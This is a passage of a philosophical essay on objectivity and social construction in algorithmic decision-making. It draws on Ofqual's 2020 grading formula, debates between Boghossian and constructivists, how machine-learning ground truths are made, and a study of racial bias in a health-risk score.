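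The minister's wish to keep results in line with earlier years belongs to Weber's first stage, so it is compatible with the ideal. Ofqual's choice of formula is harder to defend. Ofqual tested 11 or 12 candidates and judged them on accuracy, but also on equal treatment of different groups and ease of operation and explanation. The formula it chose was also the most accurate, so the other criteria may not have changed the choice. Values other than accuracy did affect the grades elsewhere, because Ofqual calculated results as if every student would have turned up for every exam. It knew this was false and assumed it because it favoured students, which is a fault by the strict ideal.

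The Royal Statistical Society identified a larger choice in the formula, which prioritised keeping national results within a percentage point or two of earlier years. Giving more weight to each student's own record might have let grades rise further. Choosing between these approaches means weighing fairness to other year groups against fairness to individuals, and the Society pointed out that fairness "is not of course a statistical concept".

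### Objectivity as open criticism

Longino attributes objectivity to communities, because individuals cannot see all their own assumptions. Suppose researchers find that a hormone and a kind of behaviour tend to occur together. This is evidence that the hormone causes the behaviour only if one assumes that hormones drive such behaviour and do not merely result from it. Researchers who share the assumption may never state it. Critics with a different outlook can point it out, so a community can correct for values that none of its members could remove alone.

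Not every exchange of opinions does this. Longino sets four conditions, and Ofqual's record on them is mixed.

1. *Venues for criticism.* Critics need recognised places to object, such as peer review. Ofqual received more than 12,500 responses to its first consultation. But Robert Halfon, who chaired the Education Committee, notes that the committee asked for immediate publication of the model on 7 July and that Ofqual released the details only on results day.
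2. *Uptake of criticism.* Objections must be able to change what the community does. The Royal Statistical Society offered Ofqual two experts, but found that the proposed confidentiality agreement would have stopped them commenting on the chosen model for some years. It asked for different terms and got no official response.
3. *Public standards.* Critics and defenders need shared standards to appeal to, which are themselves open to challenge. Ofqual had these in its legal duties to award valid grades, maintain standards and command public confidence. They gave little help when the duties conflicted.
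4. *Tempered equality of intellectual authority.* Qualified participants should share authority equally. Ofqual's ten outside advisers included a member of one of the Society's policy groups, but the Office for Statistics Regulation found limited professional agreement on the method and thought that wider technical challenge might have helped.

Ofqual's reasons for secrecy were that time was short, it did not want to alarm students, and teachers who knew the formula might have changed the grades they submitted. The last reason no longer applied once schools had sent in their grades in June.

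More criticism might not have saved the formula, and agreement is a poor guide to whether a method is sound. In Ofqual's consultation, 89% of respondents supported its aims for the statistical adjustment. Taylor later observed that people easily believe a policy is fair overall and change their minds when it affects them individually. Longino recognises the general problem that assumptions shared by a whole community escape criticism, and may even grow stronger by surviving it. She therefore distinguishes narrow justification, which requires surviving criticism from within the community, from broad justification, which requires surviving criticism from every outside perspective too. No community can complete the broad kind, because some critics live far away or have not been born. Her conditions can give people reason to trust a conclusion for now, but they cannot guarantee that it is true,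 on any account of truth.

It is also unclear whom a community must hear. If only qualified people count, somebody has to decide who is qualified, and existing members usually do. If everyone counts, experts may have to give uninformed objections the same weight as good ones. Donna Haraway's idea of situated knowledge gives a reason to look beyond the experts, because it holds that all human knowledge comes from some particular position. A panel of statisticians therefore has a perspective too. Sandra Harding starts from similar premises. Her "strong objectivity" requires researchers to examine themselves, their institutions and their practices as rigorously as their subject. She considers the usual rules of impartiality and careful method too weak, because they leave the people who apply them unexamined.

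The exam formula shows what this can add. Ofqual's equality checks compared groups of students, and the Office for Statistics Regulation found that Ofqual's public testing had concentrated on how grades were calculated, not on the effect on individuals. A strong student at a school with a weak record was well placed to notice that the formula tied her grade to the results of earlier students there.

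But a claim made from a particular position can still be wrong. In *Equity Bias*, Lockwood (2026) argues that neutral AI systems are impossible because all knowledge is situated, and says that Ofqual's formula systematically downgraded students from lower-income schools. Whether the evidence supports the claim about downgrading depends on the baseline. According to government figures that Halfon put to Ofqual, the calculated grades at grade C and above differed from teachers' grades by 10.42% for students from poorer backgrounds and 8.34% for those from richer ones, so poorer students lost more by this measure. However, Ofqual and the Office for Statistics Regulation both found that the gap between groups did not widen compared with earlier exam results. That finding is evidence against the claim that the formula created a new disadvantage, but it does not show that the old gap was fair,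 and a formula built on schools' past results was likely to preserve it.

Standpoint theorists go further than Haraway's general point by ranking some positions above others, which invites a charge of circularity. Showing that one group sees more accurately requires comparing what it sees with the facts. If the comparison relies on that group's own view, it assumes what it was meant to prove, and if it relies on an independent check, the check justifies the claim and the group's position adds nothing. The best reply is the weaker claim that a social position can make some people more likely to ask a good question, which ordinary evidence can then settle, as it did for Engqvist's primatologist Josephine. This gives institutions a good reason to consult the people a system will affect, but not to accept their conclusions untested.

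### What a machine can have by itself

Mechanical objectivity is the kind of objectivity a machine can most clearly have on its own. Anyone who ran Ofqual's formula on the same files would get the same grades. Chatbots often have less of it, because many pick words partly at random and can give different answers to the same question.

A trained model can also be accurate whether or not anybody checks, because its predictions either match the outcomes or don't. But people have to define the outcome, and they need records of it before they can know that the model is accurate. A prison service can get those records by waiting, but Ofqual never could, because the summer 2020 exams whose grades its model predicted were cancelled.

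Whether a decision is value-neutral depends on what neutrality means. A grading formula has no personal stake in the grades it awards, which is what Antony calls objectivity. The value-free ideal is stricter because it concerns people's reasons for accepting a conclusion. Ofqual assumed full attendance for moral reasons, and running the calculation on a computer did not remove those reasons.

Openness to criticism is a property of the institution that uses the software. Software can help people find errors, but an exam board has to publish its method, let outsiders test it and change it when their criticisms are right. The institution also has to give students a chance to affect their fate by showing what they can do, which none of the four meanings covers. Taylor concluded that the public will not accept grades from any process without that chance. He thought a better algorithm would have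 made little difference because students would still have lost the exam.

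## The claim that facts and truth are socially constructed

Calling a model accurate assumes that there is a fact about what happened, whatever anyone believes. Some social constructivists deny this or come close to it, because they hold that societies make the facts they state. If they are right, there are no independent facts for a machine's output to match. But people who accuse machines of bias also appeal to facts, so their accusations would have the same problem.

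Suppose a prison service's score gives members of group A an average risk of reoffending of 40%, but only 30% of them reoffend. A critic complains that the score rates the group as riskier than the facts warrant. Whether a constructivist can agree with her depends on what they think people have constructed: an institution, a category, a belief, a standard of evidence, or the facts themselves.

### Institutions and categories

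Hacking (1999), in *The Social Construction of What?*, lists books on the social construction of everything from authorship to Zulu nationalism, including danger, quarks and women refugees. The authors typically start with some X that people take for granted, so that it seems inevitable. They then argue for one or more of these claims:

1. X need not have existed, or could have been quite different.
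2. X is bad in its present form.
3. People would be much better off if they abolished X or changed it radically.

A historian can show that something was avoidable without calling it bad. But a book on the social construction of the Federal Reserve would have little point, because nobody thinks that central banks are inevitable. A book on the idea of "the economy" might be more surprising, since the idea rarely appeared on front pages in the 1950s and now seems indispensable.

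When people say that X is socially constructed, X is often an idea or a way of classifying people. For example, a book on the social construction of women refugees in Canada was about the category "woman refugee", which laws, court decisions and immigration officials had shaped, since everyone already knows that social events force women to flee their countries. Ian Hacking separates such ideas from objects, such as the women themselves, and from what he calls elevator words, such as "fact", "truth" and "reality". People use elevator words to say something about their statements, and the meanings of these words have shifted a good deal over time. Hacking is wary of arguments that depend on them.

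Money would not exist without people's agreement. Baghramian, in *Constructed Worlds, Contested Truths*, explains this with the philosopher John Searle's formula "X counts as Y in context C". A piece of paper counts as a banknote where people accept certain rules about currency. Baghramian points out that there can still be absolute truths about money. In an example of Hacking's, a tenant owes $850 on the first of the month, whatever her opinion. Harman, in *Fear of Reality*, likewise objects to treating "real" as meaning untouched by human construction, since a society is real even though people cause it to exist.

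Reoffending, like rent, depends on social institutions. Another society might have defined crime differently, but by this society's definition 30% of group A reoffended, whatever the prison service thinks. The critic can therefore accept that crime is a social institution and still make her complaint. She may also object that "high-risk offender" has come to seem a natural kind of person, although officials and statisticians invented the category. Hacking's scheme fits this objection well, but the objection is to the category and would stand even if the score were perfectly accurate.

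The first book with "social construction" in its title was Peter Berger and Thomas Luckmann's *The Social Construction of Reality* (1966). Hacking argues that they never claimed everything is a social construct. They asked how people come to experience the everyday world as solid and independent of them, and answered that this happens through dealings with others, especially face to face. A parole officer who reads "high risk" in files every day, and hears colleagues repeat it, may come to treat it as a plain feature of the prisoner. A critic could use this theory to explain why officials trust a score that is ten points too high.

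### Why people believe what they do

The philosopher Paul Boghossian argues against three more ambitious kinds of constructivism in *Fear of Knowledge* (2006), which Siegel reviewed for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Constructivists about rational explanation hold that evidence alone never explains why people believe something, because their needs and interests always play a part. Constructivists about justification hold that what counts as a good reason depends on a society's needs and interests. Constructivists about facts hold that all facts depend on a society's needs and interests. Boghossian thinks that any of these theses, if true, would make it plausible that science is just one of many equally valid ways of knowing the world.

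The thesis about explanation owes most to sociologists in Edinburgh. In 1976 David Bloor gave their approach, the Strong Programme, four tenets. Sociologists should look for the causes of beliefs. They should be impartial, explaining true and rational beliefs as well as false and irrational ones, and symmetrical, using the same types of cause for both. They should also be reflexive, accepting that the same kind of explanation applies to sociology itself. Searle, who reviewed Boghossian's book for The New York Review of Books in 2009, describes one of Bloor's examples, a study of physicists in Weimar Germany who tried to do without causality. A symmetrical explanation covers both the evidence these physicists considered and their wish to adapt physics to the values of the intellectual world around them.

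For *Laboratory Life* (1979), Bruno Latour observed a hormone research laboratory as an ethnographer. He and Steve Woolgar described its main products as inscriptions, such as graphs, instrument traces and published papers. They said that facts and reality exist, but that scientists' sense of a fact as "out there" results from their work and cannot explain why they came to accept it. Hacking thinks they were right about explanation. Cosmologists came to believe in the big bang because of background radiation and other evidence. Once all that evidence is listed, adding that the theory is true does not further explain their belief.

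Boghossian replies to Bloor by separating truth from rationality. People usually reach both true and false scientific beliefs by studying evidence, so truth and error can have the same kind of cause. But a belief reached by weighing evidence has a different cause from one reached by ignoring it. A sociologist who explains both true and false theories by the evidence must therefore explain irrational beliefs differently from rational ones, which Bloor's symmetry forbids. Searle considers this one of the best arguments in Boghossian's book, though he doubts that the causes of a belief matter much, since they do not settle whether it is true.

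In the prison case, the critic may have noticed the gap between 40% and 30% because she belongs to a campaign against the score, and the company's statistician may have missed it because he wants to keep his job. Neither cause affects the size of the gap. The causes of a person's belief matter more when others have to take that person's word for it. The sociologist Karl Mannheim used the term "unmasking" for exposing the function an idea serves, which can destroy the idea's authority without refuting it. If a prison service learns that only the vendor has measured the score's accuracy, it has a good reason to pay for another measurement.

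A related claim is that science could have gone differently. In *Constructing Quarks*, Andrew Pickering argues that physicists could have built an equally successful physics with nothing like quarks in it, though he doesn't deny that quarks exist. Most physicists find this absurd. The physicist Steven Weinberg says that the cultural influences on Maxwell's equations of electricity and magnetism "have been refined away, like slag from ore". Hacking expects thoughtful people to disagree about this forever. The critic does not have to take a side, because the way prison services assess prisoners overrates group A even if they might have developed quite different ways.

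### What counts as good evidence

The critic does need to be able to say that her evidence is good, but Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) made many readers doubt that scientists can judge evidence neutrally. Kuhn argued that scientists work within a paradigm, a shared set of problems, methods and assumptions, which affects even what they see. At dusk, an astronomer who believes that the earth stands still sees the sun go down, while a follower of Copernicus sees the horizon come up. Standards of evaluation also change with the paradigm, and a new paradigm may not solve some puzzles that the old one could. If Kuhn is right, neither observation nor method gives rival camps a neutral way to choose between paradigms. Kuhn's readers often took him for a social constructivist, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a misunderstanding.

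The sociologist Harry Collins found a similar difficulty in experiments. In the 1970s, physicists disagreed about whether anyone had detected gravitational waves. To know whether a result was correct, they had to know whether the detector was reliable, and to know that, they had to know whether it gave correct results. Collins called this circle the experimenter's regress. He concluded that scientists escape it partly through social factors, such as their careers and the interests of their community, although the world also helps determine the result.

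Allan Franklin, a physicist turned philosopher of science, replied that physicists have good ways to break the circle, including calibrating their instruments, eliminating possible sources of error and using apparatus based on well-tested theory. Collins answered that the standard for what counts as "reasonable" is social and does not come from physics. The Stanford Encyclopedia concludes that Franklin showed that the results are not arbitrary, but did not show that they reflect the facts alone.

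Anyone who tests a risk score against police records faces the same circularity, since the records don't show how many offences the police missed. An answer like Franklin's would be to compare the records with other sources, such as surveys in which people report crimes they have committed or suffered. These sources have faults too, but different ones. If they all gave a figure of about 30%, it would be hard to explain how the true figure could be 40%. That agreement would be enough for the critic, who needs a well-supported estimate rather than a standpoint free of any perspective.

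Richard Rorty, the main target of Boghossian's book, made a more general case for relativism about justification. When Galileo defended the Copernican theory, Cardinal Bellarmine treated the Bible as evidence about the heavens. Rorty held that no objective standard shows that Bellarmine was wrong to do so. Boghossian turns this into an argument:

1. If there are absolute facts about which evidence justifies which beliefs, people must be able to reach justified beliefs about those facts.
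2. They cannot, because anyone who defends a basic principle of reasoning has to rely on that principle or on others of the same system.
3. So there are no such facts, and evidence justifies a belief only relative to a system.

Boghossian thinks the relativist conclusion undermines itself. Relativists reject plain claims of the form "this evidence justifies that belief" and replace them with claims about what some system of principles permits. But those principles are general claims of the same plain form, such as the principle that seeing something normally justifies believing it. If all such claims are false, the principles are false too, and it is hard to see why anyone should care what follows from them. In his Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews article, Siegel objects that traditional relativists call the plain claims relatively true, not false. He thinks an older objection refutes relativism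 anyway. Relativists who claim that their view is better than their opponents' have given up relativism, and opponents can ignore relativists who make no such claim.

Boghossian also denies the second premise. Some principles are plainly defective, such as a requirement both to believe and not to believe what one sees. He argues that people may use the principles they start with until they have a legitimate reason to doubt them, so a circular defence is a problem only once they have such a reason. In his view, Bellarmine's system gave none, because Bellarmine relied on the same basic principles as Galileo when he read the Bible with his eyes, expected its text to be the same tomorrow, and deduced consequences from it. His trust in scripture was therefore either a conclusion he drew from those principles or inconsistent with them.

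MacFarlane, in *Boghossian, Bellarmine, and Bayes*, replies that a system can contain principles that favor different conclusions, as observation and induction already do. A strong pattern in past cases can lead someone to dismiss what they seem to see, and a clear observation can lead them to reject a pattern. Bellarmine could have weighed scripture against both without contradicting himself. MacFarlane then defends a milder relativism, in which how far evidence justifies a belief depends on what the person already believed. Bayesians, who treat degrees of belief as probabilities, calculate this by multiplying the prior odds of a claim by the number of times likelier the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

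Suppose the critic initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the score overrates group A, and the vendor thinks there is a 5% chance. Two independent audits each produce a result that is ten times more likely if the score overrates the group than if it doesn't.

| Confidence that the score overrates group A | Critic | Vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Before the audits | 50% | 5% |
| After one audit | 91% | 34% |
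| After two audits | 99% | 84% |

After one audit the vendor still thinks the score is probably fine, and by this rule he has reasoned correctly. The critic can therefore say that he is wrong, but not that he is irrational. More evidence moves him towards her view, as it would anyone who began with more than zero confidence in it. MacFarlane's relativism doesn't undermine her claim that he is wrong, because it concerns what each person is justified in believing, and the share of group A that reoffended is the same for both of them.

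### The facts themselves

Constructivism about facts would remove that common ground. Scientists have suggested that the pharaoh Ramses II died of tuberculosis. As Searle tells it in The New York Review of Books, Latour replied that this was impossible, because the bacillus had no real existence before Robert Koch discovered it in 1882. Latour compared the claim to saying that Ramses was killed by a machine gun. Searle answers that people invented the machine gun but discovered the bacillus, and nobody can discover what does not yet exist.

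The philosopher Nelson Goodman reached a similar position by thinking about constellations. People made the Big Dipper by grouping certain stars, and Goodman held that they make stars the same way, by drawing boundaries. Boghossian replies that grouping requires something to group, so some facts must hold before anyone describes them.

The description people choose affects which facts they state. Hilary Putnam imagined a world of three circles, which contains seven objects if any combination of circles also counts as an object. He inferred that the number of objects has no objective answer. Searle compares this with refusing to say how many guests came to dinner because the answer could be eight people or four couples. Once someone has said what to count, the answer is a matter of fact. In the same way, group A's rate of reoffending might be 30% by convictions and 45% by arrests. A vendor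 who defends the 40% score by switching from convictions to arrests has changed what the score is supposed to predict.

Wood's *Fear Of Knowledge by Paul Boghossian* summarises Boghossian's three objections to the thesis that all facts are constructed. First, if people construct every fact by describing the world, there were no facts before there were people, yet dinosaurs lived before then. Second, physicists use "electron" to mean, in part, something that people did not make, so someone who says that people made electrons has misunderstood the word. Third, if facts depend on a society's needs, one society could construct the fact that the earth is flat and another the fact that it is round. The earth would then be both flat and not flat, which is a contradiction.

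Rorty had a reply to all three. He accepted that people did not cause mountains or dinosaurs to exist. But he held that people can describe the world only in some vocabulary, and that they choose vocabularies for their usefulness. Boghossian agrees that people's needs affect which descriptions they adopt, but denies that this makes the facts depend on those needs. A constructivist of Rorty's kind can avoid contradiction by saying that the earth is flat according to one theory and round according to another.

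Boghossian answers with a dilemma about whether it is an absolute fact that a society accepts a certain theory. If it is, then some facts are absolute after all, and it would be odd if facts about beliefs were absolute and facts about mountains were not. If it isn't, the relativist has to say that according to a theory we accept, there is a theory we accept, according to which the earth is round, and so on without end. Nobody could understand or mean such a statement.

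Searle thinks both problems come from the deeper mistake of relativizing a claim, which changes its subject. The critic's charge was about group A, but "According to my theory, the score overrates group A" is about her. The vendor can agree that her theory implies this and add that his own does not. They would then no longer be disagreeing, and a court would have nothing to decide between them. Constructivism about all facts thus threatens the charge of bias by removing the fact that the score got wrong.

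Baghramian defends Goodman against part of this attack. Critics say that he confused making the word "star" with making stars. She replies that this criticism assumes a ready-made world, separate from language, which Goodman rejected. This shows that Goodman was consistent but gives little reason to agree with him. He still counted a description as true only if it conflicted with no firmly held beliefs, including beliefs based on recent observation and the laws of logic. A vendor who had counted the reoffenders and still insisted on 40% would fail that test, so a follower of Goodman could side with the critic against the vendor.

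### Whether a constructivist can accuse a machine of bias

Boghossian suspects that many people like relativism because it protects less powerful cultures from criticism. But he warns, in a passage MacFarlane quotes, that if every standard belongs to a particular group, the oppressed can't criticise the powerful any more than the powerful can criticise the oppressed. A software company could say that its score is valid by the standards of its own industry. Critics who had said that all facts are constructed would struggle to reply, much as critics who reject impartiality struggle with the bias paradox. Latour himself came to worry about such criticism. In the abstract of Latour (2004), *Why Has Critique Run Out of Steam?*, he warns that doubting matters of fact can only take critics further from being able to prove anything. He proposed a different kind of empiricism instead.

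Esmkhani (2024), in *The strengths of social constructivism*, argues that Boghossian mostly attacks the wrong view. Social constructivists hold that knowledge depends on social activity. Relativists hold that standards of knowledge differ between societies and have authority only within them. Someone can accept the first view without the second, because every society could happen to share the same socially produced standard. Esmkhani notes that Boghossian starts out discussing constructivism about knowledge, but the titles of his chapters on justification refer to "epistemic relativism". Boghossian therefore never refutes the claim that social activity makes standards possible.

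This distinction helps the critic because she and the vendor belong to the same society and both accept that a risk score should match what happens. If people created that standard together, the vendor is bound by it as much as she is. Even avowed relativists can say that 40% is too high by their own culture's standards. According to Hacking, Barry Barnes and Bloor hold that relativists have to sort out their beliefs using a critical version of those standards.

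Esmkhani accepts that his own arguments are social products too. He sees no contradiction, because a claim can be true of every community, including the one that makes it. He also argues that Boghossian relies on an idea of meaning that constructivists reject. For Esmkhani, the meaning of any word, including "true" and "objective", comes entirely from how a community uses it. On this view, no statement is true beyond the uses and justifications that some society accepts.

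That last step brings back part of the difficulty, even without relativism. Suppose everyone in the society trusts the score except the critic. If truth amounts to what the society's practices of justification support, she seems to be wrong until she persuades the others. Esmkhani can reply that these practices include more than the current verdict. People can always reopen the question of how to apply a rule, and if the society accepts counting as a way to check predictions, the critic can use it to show that the others are mistaken. She could therefore already be right by the society's own methods, even though everyone else disagrees.

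The reply works as long as somebody could still count. If the prison service had destroyed its records and no other evidence survived, a realist would say that the score was either too high or not, even though nobody could find out which. On Esmkhani's account, it is unclear what that claim means. A prisoner held for an extra year because of the score would probably agree with the realist.

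## How labels and categories in data are made

A prison service can count reoffenders only after someone has decided who qualifies as one and recorded the cases. Machine learning depends heavily on such work, so constructivism about categories has a much stronger case here than constructivism about all facts. Developers call the recorded answers used to train and test a system "ground truth". The term comes from remote sensing, where it means direct measurement on the ground rather than interpretation of images taken from far away. Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, argue that every ground truth in machine learning is a human construction and that other choices would have produced a different one.

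### How one laboratory made its answers

*We get the algorithms of our ground truths* (Jaton, 2017) follows three researchers at a European computer science laboratory. They wanted to write a program to find the parts of a photograph that attract people's attention, a task called saliency detection. No instrument could give them the right answers. The researchers who first tested such a program on ordinary photographs, in 1998, admitted that they had no objective reference and that observers might disagree.

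In 2007 another team, led by Liu, had avoided this problem by asking which single object in a picture attracts attention, rather than what attracts attention in general. From about 130,000 images they picked 20,840 that, in their view, contained only one such object. Three people drew a rectangle around the object in each image, and the team kept the images in which the rectangles shared more than 80% of their pixels. They discarded more than a third of the images because people disagreed about them, which left about 13,000. Nine more people then labelled 5,000 of these, and the team treated the average of their rectangles as the correct answer. Because the images were selected this way, a program could do very well on them and still be useless on a photograph of a crowded street.

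Even the shape of a label could affect a program's score. Wang and Li pointed out in 2008 that a program that traced an object's outline could score lower than a cruder one, because the labels were rectangles.

The researchers whom Jaton followed wanted to handle cluttered pictures with several objects and faces. They collected 800 images, 632 of which included faces. They were wary of a photograph of famous basketball players, since anyone who recognised a player might rate his face as more important. Thirty workers from a crowdsourcing company drew tens of thousands of rectangles for about $950. The researchers kept the regions that enough workers had marked and then spent a week tracing the outlines by hand.

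Their program beat its rivals on this ground truth, but a conference rejected the paper in June 2014. The reviewers complained that the researchers had not tested the program on anyone else's ground truth. The researchers had avoided this because the older programs would have won on the older pictures, which mostly showed one object in the centre. A year later they submitted the same program and data to a smaller conference, presenting the ground truth as their main contribution, and won a prize for the best short paper.

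Jaton concludes that programs built on different ground truths are only different and cannot be ranked. This goes a little too far. Someone who wanted to crop holiday photographs automatically could try two such programs on a few hundred and prefer one. But Jaton does show that "better at saliency detection" means little until somebody has decided what counts as salient. Jaton later called such reference data "biases", without intending any criticism, because the data define what a system has to learn (*Assessing biases, relaxing moralism*, 2021).

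### Who defines the classes and who applies them

The people who choose the categories are often far away from those who apply them. *Pixels and Weights* (Engdahl, 2025) describes a video collection recorded by almost a thousand people in several countries, who wore cameras during their daily activities. To decide what counted as a daily activity, the organisers borrowed categories from an American government survey of domestic life. In that survey, shopping and obtaining food assistance share a category, and cooking breakfast counts as household work but not childcare. The categories did not fit everyone's life, so the organisers negotiated with the volunteers and let one record rock climbing.

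Workers at two companies in the Global South then described the footage in about four million sentences. Two workers described each five-minute stretch, so that one could catch what the other missed. The guidelines required them to record visible actions, such as slicing an apple, and to leave out what the person intended or felt. Engdahl objects to the organisers' claim that they captured unscripted life "in the wild", because they had arranged much of it. The objection is fair, although a film of someone slicing an apple for the camera can still accurately show the hand movements involved.

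Annotators often disagree, and developers usually settle on a label by majority vote. If five people judge whether an online comment is abusive, the label is "abusive" whether three of them say so or all five do, so a system trained on the label cannot learn which comments divide people. Högberg and colleagues want developers to keep such disagreement as information. They accept that some of it comes from carelessness or lack of expertise, and somebody still has to work out which disagreements are mistakes. The choice of annotators matters too. The researchers who used human feedback to train a version of GPT-3, an early language model, warned in 2022 that their 40 contractors did not represent everyone the model would affect.

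Labels can also hide a practical decision. A mushroom dataset that researchers have used for decades divides mushrooms into edible and poisonous. Its makers put mushrooms of unknown edibility in the poisonous class as a precaution. That rule is sensible for a cook, but nobody can now tell which mushrooms in the class were known to be poisonous and which were unknown.

Some methods, called unsupervised, need no labels. In *Unsupervised by any other name*, Bechmann and Bowker found that one of these still involved plenty of human classification. They used it to sort text from Facebook into topics. People had to choose the number of topics, decide which words to remove from the data, and interpret the resulting clusters. In a second test, they used labeled data to train a program to predict a user's gender from an uploaded picture. The program had only two possible answers, so it could not have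 correctly classified anyone who fit neither.

The number of classes also affects how accurate a system appears. Högberg and colleagues describe a program that sorted the surface of Mars into 14 types of terrain and was right 74% of the time. When its developers merged the types into five, accuracy rose to 92%, because confusing two types in the same merged class no longer counted as an error. Högberg and colleagues say, it seems correctly, that nobody can call either scheme right without knowing its use. But the same ground would trap a rover under either scheme, and mission planners can find out which distinctions they need.

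Högberg and colleagues contrast human construction with objective truth, but much of their evidence is about ground truths that failed. Undocumented processing of some public collections of medical scans had made the task artificially easy, and a model's performance dropped by 47% on newly collected scans. This counts as a failure only because the new scans were a better guide to what the model would face in use. A category that people invented can still have good and bad measures, just as people can measure a table wrongly even though the metre is a human convention.

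### Whether a measure captures what it names

Psychologists have long had to judge such measures because they study things nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or anxiety. They call such a thing a construct, and a measure has construct validity if it captures the intended construct. Jacobs and Wallach (2021) apply this idea to algorithms in *Measurement and Fairness*, arguing that many harms result from a mismatch between a construct, such as a person's risk of committing crime, and the quantity developers use to measure it.

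Validity differs from reliability, which means that a measure gives similar results when repeated. Counting arrests is fairly reliable, since two clerks with the same files should reach the same number. Whether arrests are a valid measure of reoffending is harder to establish, and Jacobs and Wallach describe several tests. A measure should cover everything relevant, and arrests do badly on this test if the police rarely arrest people for fraud. It should also agree with other measures of the same thing, such as surveys of victims. Finally, it should not closely track something it isn't meant to measure. If arrests rise whenever a city hires more officers but victims report no more crime, the arrest count partly measures policing.

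Pardo-Guerra (2026), in *Machine Demons*, is more doubtful about measuring social categories. He jokes that sociologists have no "classometer" and must infer social class from traces such as salaries, food and taste in films. He holds that what counts as a valid measure of class or race is a theoretical and political question, which computing cannot settle. He is right that statistics cannot determine what a word means, but once people have chosen a meaning for a particular purpose, evidence can show that a measure of it is bad, as happened with a widely used score in American health care.

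### The health score that predicted costs

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers, Vogeli and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial score that helps hospitals choose patients for extra care, which includes more attention from nurses and more appointments. By industry estimates, health systems apply such tools to about 200 million people in the United States each year. Stoyanovich and Wood reprint the full article in *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, a course reader for data science students.

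The score used a year of insurance records, including age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs, but not race. Its label was the patient's total medical costs in the following year. Obermeyer and colleagues had the inputs, the scores and the later outcomes for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. Patients above the 97th percentile of the score qualified for the programme automatically. For other patients above the 55th percentile, the hospital asked a doctor to consider enrolling them.

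| | White patients | Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| Active chronic illnesses, at the 97th percentile of the score | 3.8 | 4.8 |
| Medical costs in the following year, top 5% of scores | $34,059 | $35,541 |

The score was well calibrated for both groups as a forecast of costs, but it was a biased measure of need, because Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. Accurate cost predictions understated Black patients' needs because these patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. All the patients had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poorer people find it harder to travel to a clinic or take time off work. They also cite evidence that Black patients trust the health system less and that some doctors treat them differently.

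The count of illnesses is also a proxy, since a patient usually has to see a doctor to get a diagnosis. If Black patients had less access to care, their records would probably miss more illness, and the true gap would be larger than the one in the table. Laboratory tests and blood pressure readings also showed that, at equal scores, Black patients had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia. Jacobs and Wallach recommend looking for this kind of agreement between different measures.

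Obermeyer and colleagues then trained new models that differed only in the label. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic illnesses. The model trained on the illness label was somewhat worse at finding expensive patients. Its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the model trained on cost.

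The article also reports a larger figure, which comes from a simulation. The researchers replaced healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients being swapped were equally ill. This raised the Black share of patients who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which no hospital knows in advance, so the figure measures the size of the problem and is not a forecast of what a better label would achieve.

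Doctors corrected very little of it. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected from choosing at random among patients with similar scores.

People chose cost as the label, and Obermeyer and colleagues call that choice reasonable because the programme was partly meant to save money, cost records were easy to get, and universities and public agencies had built similar tools. Nothing in the data required this choice, so a constructivist can rightly say that the score's definition of a "high-risk patient" came from people's decisions. But the criticism of the score rests on the fact that Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score, which nobody could have discovered if illness were simply whatever the score measured.

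Hospitals used the score to find people with complex health needs, which was also its stated purpose, and it was a poor measure of those needs. The manufacturer could answer that the score predicted costs well, which would be a good defence if hospitals had used it only to plan their budgets.

### Race and sex as entries in a table

The health study had to sort patients by race to find this bias, which required a rule. Obermeyer and colleagues counted patients as Black if they identified as Black, even if they also identified with another race. They counted patients as White only if they named no other race or ethnicity. A different rule would have moved some people between the groups. Other countries use quite different categories, as Pardo-Guerra notes in comparing the British and American censuses.

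Hanna and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*, criticise researchers for treating race as a fixed attribute of a person, like blood type. They distinguish several dimensions of race, including how people identify themselves, how others see them, and what they look like, which can differ for the same person. In a study of whether doctors take Black patients' pain less seriously, the relevant dimension is the race that the doctor perceives, which hospital forms may not record. In a study of whether people trust hospitals, how they identify themselves may matter more. Hanna and colleagues want researchers who collect data on race to say which dimension they measured and why it suits the question, not to stop collecting it.

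A harder dispute concerns tests of whether a decision would have been the same for someone of a different race, sex or religion. In a 2020 essay, Kusner and Loftus give the example of a program that decides visa applications. The program is "counterfactually fair" to an applicant if it would have made the same decision had that person belonged to another religion. To find out, an analyst draws a diagram of causes in which, for instance, country of origin affects religion and both affect the decision. Kusner and Loftus admit that several diagrams can fit the same data, so the analyst also needs experiments and expert knowledge.

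Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, argue that no amount of such knowledge would be enough, because the diagrams misrepresent what a social category is. Suppose a hiring program marks down applicants who have spent years caring for children. An analyst might draw an arrow from sex to years away from work, treating them as separate things. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that the expectation that women will care for children is part of what it is to be a woman in that society. If so, it is unclear what it means to change an applicant's sex while leaving the expectation unchanged, or to treat the expectation as merely an effect of sex.

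One reply is to run a narrower test, such as showing doctors two patient profiles that differ only in a name suggesting the patient's ethnicity and comparing the treatments they recommend. This measures the effect of the name without having to settle what ethnicity is. It works well for some complaints of discrimination, but Kusner and Loftus warn that it can underestimate discrimination, because few aspects of such a complex category are as easy to change as a name. The hiring program might treat "Peter" and "Petra" identically and still reject most people who had taken time off to raise children. Whether that is unfair depends on whether employers may penalise such career gaps, and Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think people should argue about that directly.

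### Predictions that change what they predict

People can respond to the categories that others apply to them. Hacking called such categories "interactive kinds" and wrote about the category "woman refugee". A woman who needs officials to recognise her as a refugee learns what they expect and may come to describe and live her life accordingly. If enough women do so, officials may revise their idea of a refugee. Pardo-Guerra contrasts this "looping effect" with the mass of an object, which stays the same however much people talk about it. He concludes that collecting more data cannot make social categories stable. That may be true over decades, but a category can remain stable enough for a hospital to measure it in a given year.

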